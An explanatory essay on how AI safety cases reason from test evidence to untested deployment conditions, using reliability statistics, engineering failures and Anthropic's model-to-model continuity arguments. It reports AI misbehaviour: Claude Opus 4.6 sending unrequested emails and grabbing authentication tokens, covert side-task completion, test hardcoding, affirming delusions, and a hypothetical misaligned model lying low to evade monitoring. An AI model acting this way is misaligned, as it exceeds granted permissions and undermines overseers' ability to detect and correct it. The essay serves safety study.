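# How AI safety cases argue about conditions never seen in deployment

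## Safety cases and the conditions nobody has observed yet

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, companies that run nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one for their regulator. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been trying to write safety cases for the most capable AI models. These are general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

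A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it in the way the release will allow. The evidence available then comes from tests, small trials and earlier models, but the safety claim is about different conditions, such as a more capable model, or the same model with access to people's email or with a hundred million users instead of a thousand. Developers can argue from the evidence to the claim in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that the evidence alone does not establish.

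### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system that can be true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or operating logs. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence and the writer's assumptions to the claim.

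In a hypothetical example, a payments company with 200 engineers wants to use an AI coding assistant that proposes changes to the company's software. An engineer must approve each change before it goes live.

- Claim: over the next six months, in this use, the assistant is very unlikely to put a serious security hole into the live payment software.
- Evidence: the assistant completed 2,000 test tasks taken from the company's past work without writing a serious hole. Separately, a colleague planted 100 faults in proposed changes, and the reviewing engineers caught 97.
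- Argument: the test tasks resemble the real work, so the assistant will seldom write a hole. Reviewers will catch most of those it does write. A hole reaches the live software only if both protections fail on the same change, which should happen very rarely.

Most of the weak points are in the argument, which assumes that reviewers catch an AI's mistakes as reliably as they catch mistakes planted by a colleague, and that they will still be reading carefully in the fifth month.

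*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds objectives and scope to a safety case's arguments and evidence. The objectives set how safe the system must be, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The paper's illustrative sketch defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in ten million that the model causes an event killing at least a thousand people. The sketch leaves one margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and another for further training. The case expires once improvements use up those margins, and the developer must then write a new one. For the payments company, the scope would specify this version of the assistant, these 200 engineers and human approval of every change.

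### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases came out of British nuclear licensing. After a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957, Parliament passed the first Nuclear Installations Act and created an inspectorate, which spent most of the 1960s overseeing the first generation of Magnox power stations, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts. Safety cases were formally introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed, often after a disaster of their own. The offshore oil industry's requirement, for example, came out of the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews the practice in six British industries and describes the change in regulation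 behind it, from rules that prescribed how to build something to goals that a company must show it has met.

Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of unobserved conditions fairly early. By 1980 it was clear that the Magnox operators meant to run their plants well past the expected safe life of 20 to 25 years. Evidence from young reactors could not show how old ones would behave, so the inspectorate developed periodic reviews to find out what was ageing and what each plant needed to keep running safely. *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's current guide for inspectors, states that the writer of a case should record any assumption that will matter later in the plant's life.

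In the best-known failure of the method, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the official inquiry he led. The aircraft had a safety case, finished in 2005, which concluded that it was safe. The hazard came from design decisions made decades earlier, but by then the fleet was also old and flying much harder than before, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft tended to describe the machine as designed and ignore its age.

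The idea reached AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four classes: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe; outside controls would stop it; it is trustworthy enough not to try; or credible AI advisers vouch for it. They expected developers to rely on these roughly in that order as models grew more powerful. Buhl and colleagues published the framework described above later that year. In October 2025 Anthropic published the first full attempt by a developer at a safety case for risks from a model's own misbehaviour. Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues object, however, that AI safety cases generally start too late in a system's life.

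*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is not called a safety case because the term might imply that Anthropic had reached a risk level fixed in advance, whereas the team was setting out how large they thought the risk was. A safety case fails if the risk is above the target, but a risk report can conclude, as this one did, that a risk is "very low, but not completely negligible" and leave open whether that is good enough. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry when he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues. Anthropic has since committed to producing a new risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. When conditions are new, an estimate of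 future risk has to go beyond past evidence, just as a claim of safety does.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

Some of the arguments depend on how developers train a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The network learns grammar, facts and many skills because they help with prediction.

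Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

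Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can read this written reasoning, often called chain of thought, when they want to know why a model did what it did. Its value as evidence depends on whether it reflects what drives the answer. Bowman and colleagues report that work on the pilot led Anthropic to change its training, partly to make this reasoning more faithful.

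Nobody ever writes down what an AI model should do in each situation. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft and reactors, where engineers build to a specification, understand the components, and can expect the same input to produce the same output. Developers learn what an AI model can do by testing it after training, and they keep learning more after release.

### How conditions can be new

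Deployment conditions are who uses a model, for what purpose, with which tools and permissions, at what scale, and under what supervision. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model encounters in use and those in its tests. It can arise in at least five ways.

The model itself may be more capable than the one assessed. Anthropic's pilot report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began, and only briefly discussed the newer models that existed by the time it was published. A business that builds on another company's model may not choose when the model changes, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier can update it without notice. If that happened to the payments company, its 2,000 tests would have been run on an earlier version of its assistant.

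Permissions can widen while the model stays the same. A model that can only answer questions cannot send an email nobody asked for. According to a company report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent with access to email, sent such emails in rare instances to finish a task, and in internal use it aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital keys that open other systems). For the coding assistant, the equivalent would be permission to release changes without an engineer's approval.

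Wider use adds risk even when each use is no riskier than before. Clymer and colleagues warn of inputs that make a model misbehave badly but are so rare that they turn up only in deployment, not in testing. Suppose one request in a million triggers a serious fault in the coding assistant. The chance that 2,000 tests would include such a request is about one in 500. Two hundred engineers making fifty requests a day each would trigger the fault about once every hundred days, and a hundred thousand engineers would trigger it about five times a day.

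The company's own engineers have no reason to trick the assistant, but some people will try if the company opens it to anyone with a free online account, the kind of access Buhl and colleagues assume in their sketch. Clymer and colleagues use this as their example of distribution shift. They say the public may collectively put far more effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions) than the testers did.

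Finally, conditions outside a model can change even if the model stays the same. Other people write "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or break a job into steps, and better scaffolding can let a model do things it failed at in last year's tests. Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers will find the best scaffolding for a task. A developer whose safety case relies on a model being unable to cause harm therefore has to argue that such advances will be small, or keep watching for them and reassess.

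In practice these changes tend to arrive together. A more capable model attracts more users, and they trust it with more permissions.

### Why testing alone cannot close the gap

The coding assistant fails at some rate *p* under the test conditions and will fail at some rate *q* under the new ones. The safety case depends on *q* being small, but the tests only estimate *p*. Going from 2,000 tests to two million would make that estimate far more precise, but it would not show how *q* relates to *p*. To draw a conclusion about *q* from *p*, the developer needs a further premise, for instance that *q* is at most twice *p*, and no amount of testing under the old conditions can supply it.

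This is a practical form of the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. Past cases support a conclusion about future ones only if the future resembles the past in the respects that matter, and past cases cannot prove that it will. A developer may have evidence of this resemblance, such as the last four model upgrades bringing no rise in failures. But that evidence is also about the past, and it applies to the fifth upgrade only if that upgrade is like the other four.

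Prediction is still worth attempting despite these problems. Engineers predict how a new bridge will behave before it opens, and they can do so safely because they have very good grounds in physics for assuming that steel of a given grade will bear load in the new bridge as it did in the old. The corresponding assumption for AI models is much weaker, for the reasons Lee and colleagues give. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view in 2024, when it called experience with safety cases for weaker models "helpful but insufficient" for stronger ones.

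Developers test under new conditions where they can, and this helps a great deal. For example, they can give a model wide permissions inside a simulated company before giving it those permissions in a real one. Because the simulation is not the real company, the argument needs a premise about how closely the two match. Developers cannot test some conditions at all, such as next year's scaffolding or the combined ingenuity of a hundred million users. Other conditions are dangerous to try for real without already knowing whether they are safe, which is what the test is meant to determine.

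### Four assumptions about what stays the same

The four classes in Clymer and colleagues' scheme describe what keeps a system safe, but not how anyone knows it will stay safe. The standard inability argument includes the claim that the model will remain incapable as people modify it during the deployment window, the period the case covers. The trustworthiness argument includes the claim that good behaviour will continue over the same period. Developers have four main ways to support such claims, and they often use several at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has separate headings for experience with prior models, training incentives and the findings of alignment tests before deployment.

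Suppose the payments company now wants to move to a newer model and let it release small changes without approval. It could point to its track record of eighteen months without a serious hole in earlier versions. This argument assumes that whatever prevented serious holes in those versions will also prevent them in the new one. If the approving engineer was part of the reason, the record is a poor guide to what will happen when the model releases changes without approval. The argument also assumes that someone would have noticed a serious hole if there had been one.

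A developer could argue from the mechanism behind a model's good behaviour. For example, it could point out that it trained the model to write secure code, that nothing in the training rewarded sabotage, and perhaps that researchers have examined the network's internals and found no sign of a problem. The developer is then assuming that it has correctly identified what causes the good behaviour, and that the same cause will operate in situations unlike those in training.

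A third option is a stress test. The company hires specialists to try to make the new model write a security hole by any means, and they fail. Their failure is much evidence of safety only if they created conditions at least as hard as those the model will meet in use. AISI observed that a failed attack is reassuring only to the extent that there are grounds for thinking the attackers were capable and had good reason to try.

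The company could instead limit its claim, asserting only that this version is safe for small changes outside the payment code until the end of June, and promise a new assessment after that. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the independent evaluation group METR, notes that Anthropic limited its claim this way, extending its conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. These limits are a safety case's applicability conditions. They reduce how much the company has to predict, but they protect people only if someone notices when use has gone outside them and is willing to stop, rather than extend the limit, as happened repeatedly with the Nimrod's retirement date.

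## What a record without failures can show

The payments company's simplest argument for its assistant is that engineers have used it for eighteen months and found no serious hole. This kind of argument has an advantage over arguments about design or training because it doesn't require anyone to know what might cause a failure. Eighteen months of use could have exposed holes from any cause, including a bad habit from training, a tired reviewer or a danger nobody has thought of. The argument is strongest when the trials resemble future use, the chance of failure stays constant, one trial's outcome doesn't affect another's, and someone would notice any failure. Statisticians can then calculate how much a clean record shows, which is less than most people expect.

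### A ceiling on the failure rate

Suppose each session with an AI model has the same unknown probability *p* of a serious failure. The chance that one session goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* sessions in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

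(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/*n*.

For the company's 2,000 clean test tasks, the ceiling on the failure rate is about one in 670. Its engineers make 10,000 requests a day, so the tests alone cannot rule out fifteen serious holes a day reaching the reviewers. A million clean sessions lower the ceiling to three in a million, which still allows anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures in a billion sessions. To lower it to one failure in a billion sessions, the developer would need three billion clean ones.

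The ceiling rises when the assumptions fail. If people notice only half of all failures, the ceiling doubles to 6/*n*. Linked outcomes can raise it further. Suppose the company built its 2,000 tasks from 50 templates, and the assistant always gets the same result on tasks from the same template. The company has then run only 50 independent trials, and the ceiling goes from 0.15% to about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles less extreme cases by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another.

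### Even odds of another run as long

A ceiling on *p* does not tell the company how likely the next *n* sessions are to go well. For that it needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a "prior" (a set of probabilities for the possible values of *p*, held before seeing any evidence) and updates it on the record. One way to represent knowing nothing is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of surviving *n* trials is

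∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

and the chance of surviving 2*n* trials is 1/(2*n* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system which has survived *n* trials will survive *n* more. It is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or barely more than a half, however large *n* is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for continuous running: after *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

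The same formula gives a much higher chance of success for small extensions. After a million sessions without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 10,000 is 99%. For the next million it is 50%, and for the next billion it is about one in a thousand. A developer who grows a service slowly, under unchanged conditions, can therefore rely on its record far more than one who goes directly from a trial to a worldwide release.

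One objection to a uniform prior is that nobody is ignorant enough to believe, before any testing, that the assistant is as likely as not to fail on more than half of its tasks. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own version of total ignorance is unrealistic, and they also consider an engineer who has some faith in how the software was built. After watching the software run for a thousand hours without failing, the engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. In their examples, the engineer can reach that conclusion only by starting with a 46% to 50% belief that the software would last a million hours, so the thousand hours of testing add almost nothing to the engineer's confidence.

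### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Regulators of civil aircraft ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

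Engineers had hoped to shorten this by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on published data from six programs. For one of them, the fitted trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This happens because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

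Redundancy doesn't remove the need for long testing either. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two should fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard, and several teams get them wrong. To show that shared failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test for as long as if they were testing the whole system. The payments company makes a similar assumption of independence when it multiplies the assistant's error rate by the reviewers' miss rate.

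The best-known modern version of the argument appears in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It concluded that developers of driverless cars "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Its benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. If the cars do sometimes kill people, it would take 8.8 billion miles to measure their death rate to within 20%. To have a good chance of showing that they are 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when the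 report was published.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate. Peter Bishop, a reliability researcher, said on a safety engineers' mailing list that a fleet could drive enough miles in a year to show the same for crashes of any kind. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the fleet drives "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A developer would learn little about driving in Boston in January from a million miles on dry suburban roads in Arizona. Statisticians can sometimes reweight a record to match a new mix of users or roads, but only for conditions that appear in the record.

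None of this sets a fixed limit on what tests can show. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that people kept attributing such a limit to them. By then, cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, and the doubts were now about whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the program that checked the results could be trusted. AI developers are in much the same position, since they can run millions of test sessions at modest cost.

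Some engineers lowered the required reliability where testing could not support it. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. To make a reactor safer than that, they had to add separate protection that did not rely on the software. Requirements have since tightened. Littlewood and Strigini note in their later article that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B, a plant from twenty years earlier.

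### What prior evidence has to supply

Developers judge a car or an AI model by more than its accident count. Strigini, Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining a record with whatever grounds for confidence existed beforehand. It is the best reply to the pessimistic arithmetic of the last few pages, and it also shows exactly how much those earlier grounds must contribute.

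An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible value of *p*, which no engineer can honestly give. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the conservative method requires only a statement such as "I am 90% sure that *p* is below one in ten million." It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

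Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that *p* is at most ε, and wants to claim that *p* is at most some larger number *b*. The least favourable prior puts all of the θ at exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above *b*, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as it can be. After *n* clean trials, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

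The table applies this to a million sessions without a failure. In each case, the assessor starts with some confidence that the model is ten times better than the target. The table shows the assessor's resulting confidence that the model meets the target.

| Confidence before use | Target: one failure in a million | Target: one failure in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 50.02% |
| 90% | 96% | 90.01% |
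| 99% | 99.6% | 99.001% |

For the easier target, an assessor who starts out 90% confident passes the usual 95% mark after a million clean sessions, where the 3/*n* rule would have required three million. For the harder target, a million sessions barely raise the assessor's confidence, and reaching 95% would take about 830 million. A modest record can therefore complete a safety case that is already nearly sufficient, but it can't replace the rest of the case.

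The developer therefore needs a reason for its starting confidence. It might point out that its methods have always produced safe systems. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument and showed that someone who knows nothing about a method beforehand and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the developer needs eight earlier systems, each already shown to meet the target, and showing that for even one of them raises the original problem again. Mathematical proof or a detailed understanding of the design can justify strong prior confidence in simple software. For AI models, which nobody builds to a specification, it is hard to see what would justify 99% confidence in a one-in-ten-billion failure rate.

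Early versions of the method assumed a record with no failures, which suits a nuclear shutdown system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends it to records that contain some, because driverless cars and other AI systems fail in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two further extensions. Bishop and colleagues worked out how to deploy cars in stages, with each stage short enough for the existing evidence to support it and each stage without failures justifying a longer one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed how safe operation before a change can count as evidence of safety after it, if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement.

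That proviso compares *p* and *q*, the failure rates under the old and new conditions, so testing under the old conditions cannot establish it. Suppose the payments company is 96% confident that its assistant met the target with human approval, and 90% confident that letting it release changes alone is no riskier. In the worst case, the 4% and 10% doubts do not overlap, and the company can be only 86% confident that the new arrangement meets the target. Another ten years without failures under human approval could reduce the 4% to almost nothing, but that would raise confidence in the new arrangement only to about 90%.

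*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, which one of the researchers behind the 2020 work posted to the mailing list in December 2025, says that the later research covers changes in a car or its use. But it also says that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and still depend heavily on the confidence people can justify before the car has driven anywhere.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

All of these calculations treat a session as either a success or a failure, which throws away information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses in a test might still get a harmful answer one time in ten thousand. If developers can measure that probability, they can see how likely each test was to fail, even when every test passed.

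*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this in a four-step method for predicting failures in deployments far larger than the test.

1. For each test query, estimate the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability *P* into a score, −log(−log *P*), which spreads out very small probabilities so that they can be compared.
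3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth is one in 100. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use for floods, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer events, for example to the worst query in 100,000.

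The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Over a wider set of tests, some with samples of only 100, the figure was 72%. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also tested system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), using multiple-choice questions with a power-seeking or self-preserving option. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option under any of the prompts were off by about five percentage points on average. Forecasts of how many prompts would make the model favour that option were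 less precise, typically off by a factor of about ten.

This improves on 3/*n* for a safety case because a developer can forecast failures before seeing any. But a factor of ten is a wide margin of error when the forecast is close to the acceptable limit. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was about a thousandfold, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries after being tested on thousands. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source. They did not study changes in what people ask, or attackers who adapt to a model's defences.

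Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

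Angell and colleagues' brute-force results show how misleading a single clean test can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely response. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million as first written and 28% in the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every "unseen" request was a variant of one they had already measured, which won't be true of requests from new users.

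In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecasting method on messier data, real user messages marked as toxic. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the most serious errors to rare kinds of input. If one message in 300 is an unusually effective attack, a test of 44 messages will probably contain none, while a deployment of 900 will probably contain several. The straight line then describes only the ordinary messages, and fitting it differently would not help.

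Their remedy is to retrain the model until its worst cases do fall on the line. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 and also made the model safer. A gentler form of the training, which barely changed the model, cut the error on the toxic messages by a factor of about three. So far they have tried the training only on models much smaller than the leading ones, and it requires examples of the rare inputs, or at least of their type. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that when conditions change, the new source of queries can look almost identical to the old one by standard statistical measures and still differ from it by any amount in its worst cases, once the deployment is large enough.

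### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at a height of roughly 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The fault was in software reused from Ariane 4, where it had never caused this failure.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and orientation. One routine aligned the system before launch. It served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept an Ariane 4 setting that left it running for about 40 seconds of flight. During that time it converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a smaller format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to fit. The software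 responded to the error as specified, by shutting down the unit. The backup unit was identical and failed in the same way at almost the same moment, so the rocket lost its guidance.

The board's findings, reproduced in C2 Wiki's *Ariane Five*, explain why the record had been clean. The designers had protected several other variables against values that were too large, but left this one unprotected without fully analysing what values it might take after lift-off. That did no harm on Ariane 4 because the rocket's path in its first 40 seconds kept the value small.

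The 3/*n* bound would have been no use here, however many times Ariane 4 had flown, because the conversion was always safe on Ariane 4's flight path but certain to fail on Ariane 5's. Engineers could have discovered this without more flights, since they knew Ariane 5's planned trajectory before the launch. According to BTW Media, they had left the trajectory out of the specification for the inertial system, and the full ground rehearsals used simulated readings in place of the real units.

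## Arguing from earlier models to more capable ones

A new AI model has no record of its own in use, while its predecessor may have handled billions of requests. Whenever developers release a new model, they therefore make a continuity argument, which is that the earlier model did no serious harm and the new one is much like it, so the new one probably won't either. Ariane 5's engineers made a similar inference when they trusted a component because it had worked on the previous rocket.

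Anthropic has published this argument for three pairs of models. The capability gap was moderate in the first two pairs and unusually large in the third.

### From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4

Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 has an appendix on the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its premise is that experience with one model is partial evidence about the next if the two have similar designs and Anthropic trains them at similar scales. Anthropic judged the differences between these two models to be moderate, and small enough to rule out a dramatic change in abilities or reasoning style. Customers had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and Anthropic's staff had used it to write code on the company's research systems. Researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for harmful goals in recent models like it. They had seen no viable attempt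 at sabotage, and no evidence that a modestly more capable model would make one.

Anthropic took "partial reassurance" from this. Sonnet 3.7 had been poor at scheming subtly even when testers tried to make it scheme, so Opus 4 was unlikely to scheme well enough to get through all its tests uncaught. Tests had found no sign that Sonnet 3.7 hid steps of its reasoning in text that people cannot follow, and Opus 4 reasons in a similar way. Anthropic had also used Sonnet 3.7 to run and score some of Opus 4's tests, and Sonnet 3.7's good behaviour in real use made it less likely to have sabotaged them.

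The appendix's most useful evidence is about distribution shift. Anthropic reported that its past models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, broad internal use, ordinary customer use and high-stakes customer use. It based this on monitoring and informal reports. Where it could not monitor use directly, it still expected affected users to report many of the most serious incidents. This is evidence about how *q*, the failure rate under new conditions, compares with *p*, the rate under the old ones. If several models have gone from testing into wide use with no visible rise in failures, a developer has some reason to expect the same of the next.

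Anthropic concluded that its tests were fairly comprehensive, because faults that appeared in use had generally appeared in testing too. One example was test hardcoding, where a model writes code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. More tentatively, Anthropic concluded that its training did not tend to produce models that behave well only when tested. If it did, Sonnet 3.7 should have behaved differently somewhere in deployment, and nobody had seen it do so.

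The match was not perfect. Anthropic's first checks on how Opus 4 responds to people with delusions were encouraging, largely because the model pushed back early in the conversation. A larger investigation after release found that it became less reliable as conversations went on, and sometimes affirmed a simulated user's serious delusions. Anthropic did not consider this relevant to sabotage, but the first checks had still missed a change in behaviour that depended on something as ordinary as the length of a conversation.

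### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The argument had first appeared in a separate report on Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. Its conclusion is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that show across most situations. It has four premises:

1. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 in much the same way as Opus 4.5.
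2. Opus 4.6 is not dramatically more capable.
3. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for fairly high-stakes work.
4. If Opus 4.5 had been pursuing harmful goals, someone would probably have noticed.

Anthropic thought the changes between the two models were unlikely to have made Opus 4.6's goals dramatically different. Testing would probably have revealed a smaller shift, such as slightly harmful goals or goals that appear only occasionally.

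Outsiders cannot fully check the first premise, because Anthropic withheld details of how the two models differ. Anthropic mentions in the same report that it had scaled up reinforcement learning "by a large factor", and that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's alignment (how well its goals match the ones its developer intended). Training can also go wrong without any change in method. For example, someone might slip harmful examples into the training data (data poisoning), which Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule out.

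General capability may also be the wrong thing to compare, because two successive models can be close in overall ability but much further apart in their ability to act covertly, which matters most to the argument. One reason given for continuity is that Opus 4.5 was clumsy at subtle scheming, so Opus 4.6 should be expected to be clumsy too. But in one targeted test, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic called this concerning but thought the model was still not good enough at it to undermine the report's other conclusions. Earlier progress in this skill was also uneven. When reasoning at length, Opus 4 kept mentioning its secret task, which made it easier to catch than the older Sonnet 3.7.

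The fourth premise depends on how closely people were watching. For more than 90% of Anthropic's staff, a supervising model checks at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands in the company's coding tool. It flags about 10,000 actions a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 of the transcripts. In a trial, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic also estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misbehaviour in its models at any given time. It can see far less of how other companies and governments use Claude, and it admits that its own follow-up investigations may miss subtle misalignment. In 2025, METR suggested that Anthropic collect and document incidents more thoroughly, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would carry more weight.

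Anthropic says that arguments of this form cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe, because each argument depends on experience with a similar earlier model.

### A model that waits

A misaligned model might decide that it must avoid being caught, and do nothing harmful for months after release. Anthropic concedes that good behaviour in high-stakes use would then be insufficient evidence of alignment. Suppose a developer starts out 90% confident that a model is safe, with a 9% chance that it has harmful goals and acts on them visibly, and a 1% chance that it has harmful goals and is waiting. A long record without incidents rules out the visibly harmful case. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is waiting then rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because a waiting model would have produced the same record as a safe one.

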